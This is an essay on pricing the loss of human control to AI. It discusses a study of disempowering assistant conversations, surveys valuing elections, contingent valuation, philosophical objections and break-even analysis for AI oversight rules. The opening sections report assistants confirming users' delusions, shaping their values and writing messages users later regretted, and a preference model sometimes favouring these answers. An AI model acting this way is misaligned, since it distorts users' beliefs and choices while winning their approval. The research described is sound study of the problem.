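They called a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. If she is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, an assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or press her into ranking jobs above wildlife when that is not her own view. Or she might ask it to write her public comment and then send the comment even though it misstates her view. Losing a skill does not count by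 itself, so a driver who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has not been disempowered in this sense.

A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these three kinds of harm. A smaller Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then graded the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted values, for example, moderate meant that a user regularly let the AI judge right and wrong, and severe meant that the user systematically handed moral judgement over to it. More than 95% of the larger model's grades fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a grade of "mild" counts as agreeing with a grade of "moderate".

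Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI could seriously distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For example, the AI might confirm a user's delusion that her relatives and the government were spying on her. At 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider conservative for a chatbot, that rate would mean 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development.

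The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have taken an action that did not fit their values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

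Users can rate Claude's answers with a thumbs up or down. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline, for all three kinds of harm. The researchers also tested a preference model, which companies train to predict which answers people will like and then use to train assistants. It sometimes favoured the more disempowering answer, even though its developers had trained it to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness.

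It is difficult to read a price for control from people's choices when they will pay more to give it up. Suppose one assistant asks a user what she wants to tell her sister, and another writes the whole message. If she will pay $5 a month for the first and $8 for the second, the apparent price of using her own judgement is minus $3. A cost-benefit analysis based on her choices would record a benefit when she switched to the second, even if she later felt that the messages were not hers.

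The ratings may be weak evidence. Only some users give them, and a thumbs up can come minutes after an answer, long before any regret. The higher approval might also come from the topics, because a person in distress may be grateful for any reply. Some people may also want to defer, which the researchers accept is often reasonable, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. For those people, a price of zero or less could be accurate, and the regrets show only that it is wrong for some users.

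### Getting used to having less control

Even a careful buyer's choices depend on what she is used to. The social theorist Jon Elster discussed such adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach must be sour. Suppose a woman who manages her own savings would want $500 a year to hand them over to an AI system permanently. After ten years with the system, she has forgotten most of what she knew and would pay only $50 a year to take the job back. An analyst who surveyed her before the change would estimate a loss ten times as large as if he surveyed her afterwards.

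This gap would bias the calculation against protecting control. The longer people went without it, the less they would pay to recover it. *Who's in Charge?* adds that a person's situation can change along with her tastes. Someone who acts on distorted beliefs may end up in a job or a relationship that reflects those beliefs, and then make her next choice from that situation.

A common reply is that circumstances shape every preference, including people's tastes in food and music, so an analyst who excluded all adapted preferences would have none left. Adapting can also be a gain, because a person who has stopped minding the loss of a tedious chore is no longer worse off without it. It is also not obvious that the earlier price is the better one to use, since the woman who wanted $500 had never tried the alternative and may have feared it more than she needed to.

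One way to choose between the two prices is to ask whether she would still approve of the change if she understood how it came about. This test works for the savings, provided she can still judge the question, but it fails in the case that matters most here, where she has lost the ability to judge. The philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum avoid the problem by treating freedom of choice as part of a good life, apart from the outcomes it produces. On that view, a person can lose something important without missing it. But their approach doesn't give the analyst a price, and somebody still has to decide which freedoms to count.

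### When everyone gives up a little

People could know exactly what they were giving up and still make choices that left everyone worse off. Suppose each person in a country of one million would gain $100 a year by letting AI systems handle their work and their dealings with officials. Each person who does so makes the government slightly less dependent on its citizens, which costs everyone a fiftieth of a cent a year. That loss is too small to notice, so everyone accepts the $100. But together their decisions cost each person $200 a year, leaving everyone $100 a year worse off.

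An economist who looked at these choices would conclude that control was worth less than $100 to each person, when it was worth $200. A person who refused would give up her $100 and save herself a fiftieth of a cent. If teams of people and AI systems outcompete people working alone, as *Who's in Charge?* predicts, a worker who turns the systems down may also lose her job, so her decision to use them is mainly evidence that she needs the wage.

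Economists' standard answer to this kind of problem, as with pollution, is for the government to tax each decision or set a limit for everyone once it is known how much each decision costs other people. Here nobody knows the cost, or even whether there is one. If each person's decision cost everyone only a two-hundredth of a cent, the total loss would be $50 each, and people would be right to accept the $100. Some delegation probably helps other people, for instance when an AI system drives more safely than its owner. People would accept the $100 whether or not their decisions did more harm than good, so their choices cannot show which is true.

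An analyst could instead ask what each person would pay for a rule that bound everyone. In the first version of the example, a rule against delegating would leave each person $100 a year better off, so everyone should agree to pay $60 a year for it, even though each had accepted $100 to give up control when deciding alone. But the question is hypothetical, and no money changes hands. A referendum would be closer to a real choice because the result would apply to everyone. But a single vote is so unlikely to decide the outcome that a voter could back the rule without seriously considering whether it was worth $60 to her.

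## Can democratic responsiveness be given a price, and should it be?

What people pay to run their own affairs reveals little about what they would pay for a responsive government. Researchers have studied the value of responsive government directly, by asking people to choose between imaginary societies and by comparing how satisfied people are in places with more and fewer political rights. But a price is for a given amount of something, so an analyst first has to measure how responsive a government is, and political scientists disagree about how to do that.

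### How closely does policy follow the public?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made the best-known attempt to measure democratic responsiveness in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They gathered 1,779 questions from national polls between 1981 and 2002, each about a proposed policy change, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, using the latter to represent the economic elite. They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups were for or against the change.

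On its own, middle-income support predicted policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64. But people in the middle and at the 90th percentile usually want the same things, so a government that followed only the affluent would often do what the middle wanted too. When Gilens and Page put all three groups into one equation, the coefficient for the middle fell to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, while it was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for the interest groups. A change had about an 18% chance of becoming policy when one in five affluent people supported it, and about a 45% chance when four in five did.

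This result depends on the few cases in which the rich and the middle disagree. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that the method tends to greatly underestimate the influence of the middle. Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy* reported on a conference paper by J. Alexander Branham, who called the outcome of such disagreements "basically a coin flip". When Branham and two colleagues published the work in 2017, they counted 185 proposals on which majorities of the two groups took opposite sides, and the rich got their way on 53%. With so few cases, though, the rich could still have a real advantage of several points.

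Middle-income and affluent Americans may support policies to different degrees but still rank them in the same order. Suppose 60% of the middle and 75% of the affluent support one proposal, while 40% and 55% support another. The groups are 15 points apart on both, but if only the first becomes law, each group gets the one it likes more. Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, found that on issues where the groups' support diverged, policy still ended up about where it would have if officials had followed only the middle. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that policy did not match middle-class wishes often enough to suggest that middle-income Americans were satisfied with it.

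Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, has since challenged the practice of studying only issues on which income groups differ. That sounds like the right way to see who wins, but he argues that it produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two sets of data disappears when someone combines them. These invented figures show how that can happen:

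| Proposals | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent are keener | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Affluent are keener | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Poor are keener | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Poor are keener | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Within each kind of proposal, the chance of becoming law is 10 points higher when support among the poor is 20 points higher. When all the proposals are combined, the average chance is 30% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor are in favour, so their wishes seem not to matter.

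But the same figures would also appear if officials listened only to the affluent, because each proposal's chance of adoption is half the affluent's support plus five points. The paradox therefore removes one argument that the poor have no influence, but it doesn't show that they have any. In a blog exchange about the paper, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), Enns doubted that the gap between the two kinds of proposal matches any idea of policy advantage that political scientists use.

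Both sides accept that richer and poorer Americans often want the same policies. They disagree about influence, meaning what the government would have done if the public had wanted something else. Agreement between policy and majority opinion is easier to measure, since an analyst can count the decisions that match. But a state whose AI systems predicted and supplied what citizens wanted would score highly on agreement even if citizens could not make it do anything. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose influence. If average Americans already had almost none in the 1980s and 1990s, a safeguard would have little left to protect in the United States. If the critics are right, it might have a lot, and an analyst pricing the safeguard would have to choose between the two readings.

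### What would people accept to live without elections?

The difference between a country with free elections and one without is simpler to price. *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023) priced it by surveying about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Each person saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. The societies varied at random in six ways: whether people chose the national government in free elections, the respondent's own income, average income, inequality, public health insurance, and whether effort or connections helped people get ahead.

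Because the features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one added to a society's rating. Dividing the effect of free elections by the effect of income gives a price for elections. If elections raised the rating by one point, and extra income equal to the national average raised it by half a point, elections would be worth two average incomes. The study found that elections were worth extra income equal to 168% of the average in Brazil ($2,141 a month, in dollars adjusted for local prices), 236% in France ($9,714) and 219% in the United States ($13,165). About one respondent in five slightly preferred a society without elections.

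Adserà and colleagues concluded that people would give up free elections only if their incomes at least tripled, but the incomes in their experiment ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the average. The largest difference between two societies was therefore 45% of average income, and the estimated prices are about four to five times that difference. These estimates are correct only if the value of a raise grows in proportion to its size.

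A newer experiment offered a much wider range. In *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (2026), the same three researchers surveyed eight countries, with personal incomes from about a third of the average to nearly three times it. They also varied how often people were afraid to walk alone at night. The paper is inconsistent about the American price. The abstract puts it at twice the average income, the main estimate is about one average income, and the median respondent's price is 119% of it. All of these are below the 2023 figure. The medians for all eight countries were:

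| Country | Extra income needed to give up free elections, as a share of the national average | Range for the middle half of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 170% | 152% to 190% |
| United States | 119% | 91% to 151% |
| Mexico | 90% | 79% to 103% |
| South Africa | 80% | 65% to 101% |
| Philippines | 67% | 53% to 92% |
| India (cities) | 46% | 27% to 76% |
| Singapore | 41% | 34% to 50% |
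| China (cities) | 27% | 19% to 36% |

The value people placed on income and safety was similar across the eight countries, but the value they placed on elections varied widely. Country accounted for 54% of the explained variation in how much people valued elections, compared with 28% in how much they valued income and 30% in how much they valued safety. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to say what they thought. Others may value elections less because they have never had a real one and are used to doing without. If analysts used local prices, they would assign the least value to protecting elections in places without real ones.

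People who imagined having a below-average income would have given up elections for an extra 20% to 50% of average income, while those who imagined an above-average income wanted 50% to 100%. Elections mattered about equally to both groups, but extra money mattered less to the richer one. If AI made people richer, they would therefore need more money to compensate them for losing elections, which helps the case for protecting democracy in a boom.

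At $13,165 a month, compensating about 260 million American adults would take $41 trillion a year, when the whole economy produces roughly $30 trillion. The 2026 median of 119% gives $22 trillion. Adserà and colleagues call their figure willingness to pay, but it is the compensation people would want for a loss, which economists call willingness to accept. Someone who earns $6,000 a month cannot pay $13,165 a month to keep elections, though she can refuse to give them up for less. An analyst who assumed that people had a right to elections would use the compensation figure, while assuming that they had to buy the right would give a much smaller number, limited by their incomes.

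The respondents also had to assume that the extra income would arrive. A government that had abolished elections could stop paying it, and nobody could vote the government out. A person who expected this would want far more than the survey price, or might refuse any offer.

### Are people with more votes happier?

Surveys of life satisfaction can provide evidence of what democratic rights are worth to people without asking them to imagine losing those rights. Swiss citizens can demand a vote on a law or propose one themselves, more easily in some of the 26 cantons than in others. Frey and Stutzer (2000), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, scored each canton's rights from 1 to 6 and compared the scores with interviews in which more than 6,000 residents rated their satisfaction with life. After allowing for income, employment, age and other differences, each extra point on the index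 went with a rise of 2.8 percentage points in the share of people who gave the top rating. The gap between Geneva, which scored 1.75, and Basel-Landschaft, which scored 5.69, corresponds to a difference of about 11 percentage points.

To price this effect, an analyst would compare it with the effect of money. If an extra 1,000 francs a month raised the same share by 1.4 points (an invented figure), a point of direct democracy would be worth 2,000 francs a month.

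Some of the benefit of direct democracy might come from better decisions and some from having a say. Foreigners help separate the two because they live under the same laws and taxes as citizens but cannot vote. Direct democracy was associated with higher satisfaction among foreigners too, but less strongly than among citizens. Frey, Kucher and Stutzer concluded in *Outcome, Process & Power in Direct Democracy* that people benefit from the political process itself as well as from its results. If so, an analyst who priced only the quality of government would miss part of what people lose when their votes stop mattering.

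The link between direct democracy and life satisfaction has not held up well. German-speaking cantons tend to have more direct democracy, and reported satisfaction also differs between language regions. *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008) used newer data and controlled for language and religion. It found no robust link once it allowed for language, and no effect within any language group. *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, 2012) also found very little evidence of a link across the 26 cantons.

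*Institutions and Life Satisfaction* (Berggren and Bjornskov, 2020), a later review of the wider research, still listed democracy and direct democracy among the institutions linked to life satisfaction. Comparisons between countries have the same weakness as the Swiss one, since democracies differ from dictatorships in much more than their elections. The Swiss data also cannot show what losing democracy would be like, because every canton has it. Even a solid Swiss result would only have put a price on having more votes in a country where people already vote often.

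### The price of an oil spill

Economists have argued for decades about whether surveys can measure the value of things people cannot buy. The dispute grew after March 1989, when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Jerry Hausman, Gregory Leonard and Daniel McFadden put the value of lost fishing trips and other recreation at about $4m. But many Americans who would never visit Alaska also minded the damage. Economists call the value people place on something, apart from any use they make of it, passive-use value, and it cannot be inferred from what people buy.

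In *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*, written for the state of Alaska, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992) tried to measure these losses from the Exxon Valdez oil spill by contingent valuation, which means asking people what they would pay under described conditions. Interviewers visited 1,043 people across the United States, told them about the spill, and described a plan to prevent another of the same size by having ships escort tankers for ten years, paid for by a one-off tax on every household. Respondents said whether they would vote for the plan if it cost their household $10, $30, $60 or $120. The median household would have paid $31, which came to about $2.8bn for the country, or about 700 times the estimate for recreation.

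The vote format avoids one difficulty with inferring a price from private choices, because everyone pays the tax and everyone is protected. A similar survey could ask people how they would vote, at different levels of tax, on a law requiring officials to be able to explain and reverse AI decisions.

In 1993 a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow reviewed the method for the federal agency writing rules on oil-spill damages. The panel concluded that a survey could produce figures reliable enough to be a starting point for a court if its designers followed strict rules, such as interviewing people in person, asking for a yes-or-no vote on a tax, and reminding people that they could spend the money on other things. It also recommended asking what people would pay instead of what they would accept, because this gives a lower, more cautious figure. An analyst who followed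 that advice for elections would leave out most of the $41 trillion.

The panel also wanted evidence that people would pay more for a larger benefit, because some surveys had failed this test. William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of people what they would pay to save migrating birds from dying in oil ponds, in a study reissued as *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (2010). The first group heard that the plan would save 2,000 birds, the second 20,000 and the third 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88. One explanation is that people were paying for the good feeling of helping birds, which does not depend on how many birds they help.

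Defenders of surveys blame the design of the bird study. Its interviewers also gave the deaths as percentages of the bird population, which ranged from well under 1% to about 2%, so people may reasonably have seen little difference between the three cases. Carson, Flores and Meade, in *Contingent Valuation* (2001), point to more than 30 other tests in which people offered more money for a larger amount of the good. Critics answer that the increase is often far too small. Both sides can be right, because a survey can pass the test even if people offer only 10% more for ten times as much.

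This matters for disempowerment because most safeguards would only change a small probability. Suppose one group learns that a law would cut the chance of losing free elections this century from 5% to 4%, and another learns that it would cut it to 1%. If they offered $80 and $88, as people did for the birds, the first group would be valuing each percentage point of protection at $80 and the second at $22. A campaigner could get a higher total by splitting the law into four steps and asking about each separately. The experiments with imaginary societies offered either free elections or none, so they give no evidence on whether people would value small risks to democracy more consistently.

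### Is a price the wrong kind of answer?

Better surveys would not satisfy critics who think a price for democracy answers the wrong question. The philosopher Mark Sagoff, in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), argued that people judge public questions as citizens, not as consumers. He asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many said they would ski there and few said they would visit the wilderness, but nearly all thought the government should not allow the resort. An economist who measured what they would pay would conclude that they wanted it built. Sagoff thought that deciding the question this way was like deciding a court case by which side wanted more strongly to win. Citizens give reasons for their views, which others can answer, but the amount they would pay is not a reason.

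The Alaskan survey partly answers Sagoff because it asked people to vote on a public plan rather than buy something. But the analyst still converted those votes into money and ignored why people had voted that way. Sagoff's argument is strongest when a society is deciding whether to have elections at all. It is less useful when citizens have already agreed that officials should check AI decisions and need to know how many to hire, because they would have to consider the cost however carefully they deliberated.

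Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) argues that we value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. We use a tool, respect a person and love a friend, and someone who treats a friend as a tool has misunderstood friendship. A price suits things that people use and exchange, but it does not suit a vote, which is illegal to buy almost everywhere even though both buyer and seller expect to gain. On this view, asking someone how much income she would accept to give up elections is close to asking what bribe she would take.

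But using a price in an analysis is different from offering to trade at that price. Regulators value a life at about $10m when they decide how much to spend on safer roads, but this does not allow anyone to kill for $10m. A figure for democracy could help a government choose between two ways of protecting it. Anderson's objection applies most clearly when an analyst uses the figure to show that people would be better off with money and no vote. The Kaldor-Hicks test, which many economists use, makes the problem worse because it approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

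Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), asked whether some values can be measured on the same scale. He called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Suppose a woman cannot say whether she would be better off in a democracy on her present income or in a dictatorship with an extra $5,000 a month. If the two were exactly equal, another $200 a month should make the dictatorship better. If she still cannot say, the options were not equal, and no single sum would exactly compensate her for losing democracy.

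Surveys do not detect this, because they make people choose. Some philosophers, including John Broome, think that such cases are usually vague and that the values still share a scale. Either way, the analyst could work with a range. If the woman would certainly refuse an extra $2,000 a month and certainly accept $12,000, the analyst can settle cases outside those limits but not those between them. Someone who would refuse any sum has no upper limit, so the analyst has to leave that person out of an average or invent a number.

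Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling were more concerned with what agencies do in practice. In *Priceless* (2004), they argued that regulators' prices for health and nature are often arbitrary, and that benefits without a price are left out of the total. When the Environmental Protection Agency needed a price for non-fatal bladder cancer, for example, it used one from a survey that asked shoppers about chronic bronchitis. In a later paper with Rachel Massey, they argued that cost-benefit analysis, using the information available at the time, would have given the wrong answer on past decisions such as removing lead from American petrol.

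Their objection fits disempowerment well. The same three researchers, using the same basic method, produced both the $41 trillion and $22 trillion estimates for elections, and a regulator could pick whichever supported the decision she had already made. Leaving the price out is not neutral either, as the £0 entries for the human review of loans showed. But the objection concerns bad and missing estimates, so a reliable way to measure what people lose would greatly weaken it, though not Anderson's or Raz's objections.

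### Who decides what self-government is worth?

Putting a price on democracy can be circular in a way that pricing birds or the damage from oil spills is not. To get one national price from a survey, somebody has to decide whose answers count, how to combine them and what to do about people who refuse to answer. Those are political decisions, and in a democracy people make them by voting. An analyst who used the price to decide whether to keep voting would be judging voting by a number that already depended on a choice about how to make collective decisions.

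The result can depend on how people's answers are combined. Suppose a country has 100 people, and 99 of them would each pay $100 a year to keep elections. The last is a very rich man who would pay $20,000 to run the country alone. Adding up what people would pay favors dictatorship by $20,000 to $9,900, while counting heads favors democracy by 99 to 1. Economists can correct for wealth by giving more weight to poor people's dollars, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the rich man will disagree with them.

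Even the Alaskan survey involved a choice about how to combine households' answers. Its $31 was a median, the tax at which half the households would vote for the plan, so the researchers in effect used majority rule. An average would have been higher, because it gives more weight to the people who would pay the most. A court can decide which to use for an oil spill, but when an analyst is pricing elections, choosing between majority rule and willingness to pay is a version of the question the analyst wanted to answer.

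A survey taken today also leaves out people who will have to live with the result. If 60% of adults agreed to give up elections for a higher income, they would bind the other 40% and everyone born later, who could not vote to reverse the deal. Many countries make it harder to change the constitution than to pass an ordinary law, partly for this reason.

Some economists who study happiness accept a limit of this kind on their own work. Frey and Stutzer warned that the government should not simply try to maximise measured happiness. They thought happiness research instead strengthened the case for letting people decide through good democratic institutions. Their argument would count against a government that raised satisfaction scores without answering to voters.

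The circularity is harmless for smaller decisions. A parliament can set the budget for its own elections, even wrongly, without deciding whether parliaments should exist. If it spends too little on checking AI decisions, voters can complain and the next parliament can spend more. The circularity becomes a problem again when a decision would weaken the means of correcting it, for instance by removing the officials who could still explain how the system works.

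### Every budget implies a price

Cass Sunstein, who defended cost-benefit analysis of financial rules, has long argued that governments cannot avoid such trade-offs by refusing to discuss them. He accepts much of the criticism, and in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994) he agreed that people value things in different ways and that a single scale can hide those differences. But no government spends everything it has on protecting democracy, so each one decides, openly or not, that some protection is not worth its cost.

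Suppose a government refuses to spend £50m on keeping polling stations open for an extra day, which would bring in 400,000 more voters. It is treating an extra vote as worth less than £125. If it also spends £300 per extra vote on a postal scheme, it could get more votes by moving that money to the extra day. Officials can use this calculation to see that the two decisions are inconsistent without believing that a vote is really worth £125.

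The implied price applies only to small changes. Multiplying £125 by 40 million voters gives £5bn, but nobody would sell the country's elections for that. The government compared a few more votes with a little more money, while the other votes and the rest of the system stayed in place. Sunstein's argument therefore works for deciding how much more protection to buy, but it cannot put a value on having a responsive government at all. A critic can accept every trade-off he describes and still deny that they add up to a price for democracy.

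If democracy weakens gradually, the public may never be asked whether it accepts the combined loss. In a 2024 experiment, researchers asked people in Britain, Spain, Poland, Hungary, Sweden, Portugal and Israel about imaginary countries that differed in whether they had free elections and five other protections: a free press, the right to protest, obedience to the courts, oversight by parliament and a government that keeps to the law. On average, Israelis would have given up parliamentary oversight for 13% more income, and free elections for 90% more. In Spain the figures were 43% and 101%. But in all seven countries, it would have taken a larger rise in income to win a majority for dropping all five protections together than for dropping elections. If a government removed the protections one at a time, a fairly small rise in income could make up for each loss, and an analyst who assessed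 each change separately could approve all five, although most people might have rejected the package.

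## How far does break-even analysis get without a price?

A benefit without a price can easily count as zero. In the example of human review for loans, two of the rule's effects counted as £0 because they lay outside GDP. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did something similar with the health benefits of clean air, even though it already had a price for them.

On 12 January the agency released its economic analysis of a rule on gas-burning turbines. In it, the agency said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Long-term exposure to these pollutants is linked to asthma, heart and lung disease, and early death. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved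 by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reports that the same wording will accompany every proposal from the agency's air office, including the repeal of limits on greenhouse gases from power plants.

Hirji reports in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* that the EPA argued its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". A spokeswoman told her that not monetising a health effect is different from not considering it, and the agency will still estimate how much pollution a rule prevents. But the costs to industry remain in dollars. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, told NPR that benefits without a comparable figure are easier to ignore, according to KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026).

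The missing figures are large. HealthDay's *EPA May Stop Assessing Health Benefits When Setting Air Pollution Rules* (2026) reports that the agency had estimated up to $77 of health benefits for every $1 spent on reducing fine particles, and up to 4,500 early deaths avoided in 2032 under the limits it tightened during the Biden administration. Those estimates may be too high, but doubt about whether a benefit is $77 or $20 doesn't justify omitting it. Joseph Goffman, who ran the air office under President Biden, told Hirji that the agency could publish a range, as it had done before. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, puts the harm from dirtier air after the repeal of standards for cars and power plants at about $780bn.

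The change leaves the law as it was. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) notes that the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set pollution limits without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits. Where the law gives no such instruction, an official who has costs in dollars and benefits described only in words needs a way to compare them.

### What the American guidance asks for

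The White House budget office tells agencies how to do this in Circular A-4, its manual for analysing regulations. Since the office withdrew the 2023 revision, the 2003 text applies again. (In April 2025 the office's director also brought back the 1992 version of a companion manual for federal programmes, as Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, instructed agencies.)

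The 2003 text says that agencies cannot always express important effects in money, and that the option with the largest monetised gain may then not be the best one. If the unpriced effects are likely to matter, the circular recommends a threshold or break-even analysis, which works out how small those effects could be before the rule's benefits no longer exceeded its costs. It also says agencies should explain which unpriced effects matter most, and why.

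An official who distrusted the estimates of deaths from air pollution could still use break-even analysis. If a rule cost industry $100m a year and each death avoided was worth $10m, the rule would break even by preventing ten deaths a year. The official would then have to decide whether it could plausibly prevent at least ten, which is easier than deciding whether the true number was 40 or 60.

Executive Order 13563, which President Obama signed in 2011, covers benefits that are hard to price for other reasons. It directs agencies to quantify costs and benefits as accurately as possible, but lets them consider "values that are difficult or impossible to quantify, including equity, human dignity, fairness". Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, notes that the mention of human dignity was new. While he oversaw White House review of regulations, the Department of Justice completed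 two rules in which dignity mattered a great deal.

### Prisons and toilets

The department issued *National Standards To Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Prison Rape* (2012), as a 2003 law required. Complying would cost prisons, jails and juvenile facilities $468.5m a year. The department did not estimate how many assaults the standards would prevent, so it calculated how many they would need to prevent to break even.

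That required a value for preventing one case. A survey that asked people in one part of the country what they would pay to prevent a rape gave about $310,000, and legal compensation awards gave about $480,000. For juveniles, the department used $675,000. With these and lower values for less serious abuse, it put the yearly harm at $46.6bn in prisons and jails and $5.2bn in juvenile facilities. The standards cost 0.9% of that total. According to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, they would therefore break even if they reduced the number of victims by about 1,671 a year, or less than 1%, and the department considered the costs amply justified.

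The department's prices are poorly supported. Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, calculates in *Breaking Bad* (2014) that they imply someone would accept a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of rape for about $4,000 more in pay, which he sees no reason to believe. Sunstein objects that the survey asked about rape in general and asked the public instead of the people at risk. Prisoners' own willingness to pay would be no better a guide, since they have little money. Yet even if the true values were a tenth of the department's, the standards would have to prevent about 9% of the abuse to break even, which is still not a demanding target. The bigger problem, as Sunstein says, is that the department never explained why the standards would prevent at least 1,671 cases.

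In 2010 the Department of Justice had required more floor space beside the toilet in newly built or altered single-user toilet rooms. With that space, a wheelchair user can move across from the side, often without another person's help. The department could price some of the benefits but not safety, independence, or the avoidance of stigma and humiliation. It therefore divided the cost that the priced benefits did not cover by the number of times disabled people would use the rooms:

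| | Door opens outwards | Door opens inwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cost not covered by priced benefits, per year | $32.6m | $19.1m |
| Uses per year | 677m | 8.7m |
| Value needed per use | just under 5 cents | about $2.20 |

The department thought the unpriced benefits were probably worth more than this. But Sunstein warns that dividing a cost into tiny pieces can make almost any rule look cheap. For someone who uses such a toilet twice a day on 300 working days a year, $2.20 a visit comes to $1,320 a year, and 5 cents a visit comes to $30. An official might accept $2.20 without much thought and hesitate over $1,320, though the judgement is the same.

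The department also tried to put a price on stigma. In one study, about 20% of disabled passengers used ordinary public transport although a separate dial-a-ride service was available to them. The department assumed that they wanted to avoid standing out, and raised the value of their time by 25%. For rooms whose doors open outwards, this cut the uncovered cost over the life of the rule from $454m to $316m. The department left the adjustment out of its main results, partly because little research supported it. Passengers could also have had other reasons for using ordinary transport.

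### The formula, and what it says about banks

Both rules deal with events that happen many times a year. For a rare disaster, the analyst replaces the number of cases with a probability. A rule is worth its cost if the fall in the yearly probability of the disaster, multiplied by the harm it would do, is at least as large as the yearly cost. Rearranging gives the smallest harm that would justify the rule:

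required harm = yearly cost ÷ fall in yearly probability

Raising banks' capital ratio from 10% to 11% costs 0.09% of GDP a year and, on the Basel Committee's averages, lowers the yearly probability of a crisis by 0.4 percentage points. Dividing 0.09% by 0.004 gives 22.5%, so the increase is worthwhile if a crisis costs at least 22.5% of a year's GDP. That is just above the committee's estimate for temporary damage and well below its two higher estimates. A regulator using this result only has to decide whether crises usually leave some lasting damage, not which of the three estimates to use.

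The same division for other steps gives a series of thresholds:

| Rise in capital ratio | Fall in yearly probability of a crisis | Smallest crisis cost that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 7% to 8% | 1.6 points | 6% of GDP |
| 9% to 10% | 0.5 points | 18% of GDP |
| 10% to 11% | 0.4 points | 22.5% of GDP |
| 11% to 12% | 0.3 points | 30% of GDP |
| 12% to 13% | 0.2 points | 45% of GDP |

Hardly anyone who has studied banking crises thinks they cost less than 6% of GDP, so the first step needs no further argument. Justifying the last step requires a firm view about how long the damage lasts. If extra capital costs half as much as the committee assumed, every threshold falls by half.

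When the cost of the harm is known, the formula can give the break-even probability instead. In 2013 the US Coast Guard proposed a rule on readers for transport workers' identity cards, at a cost of $26.5m a year. It estimated that the terrorist attacks it was considering would cost about $3.5bn each on average. To break even, the readers would have to prevent one such attack every 131 years, which means cutting the yearly probability by about 0.8 percentage points. The Coast Guard did not know whether they would. The bank regulators had estimates of both the cost of a crisis and the change in its probability.

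### An oversight rule for AI

Suppose that a country requires people to check important decisions made by AI systems, to prevent severe and permanent disempowerment, and that the rule costs 0.1% of GDP a year. The less the rule reduces the risk, the worse disempowerment must be for the rule to break even. The last column expresses that harm as a loss that recurs every year forever, using a 3% discount rate.

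| Fall in yearly risk | Required harm | The same harm as a yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10% of a year's GDP | 0.3% of GDP |
| 0.1 points | one year's GDP | 3% of GDP |
| 0.01 points | ten years' GDP | 30% of GDP |
| 0.001 points | 100 years' GDP | 300% of GDP |

In the United States, where GDP is about $115,000 per adult, the second row means that losing influence for good must be as bad as losing about $3,500 a year. Many people would say it is. In the third row the loss is about $35,000 a year, and more people would hesitate. In either case, people only have to judge whether the harm is above or below that amount, without naming an exact price, and those with very different values might still agree.

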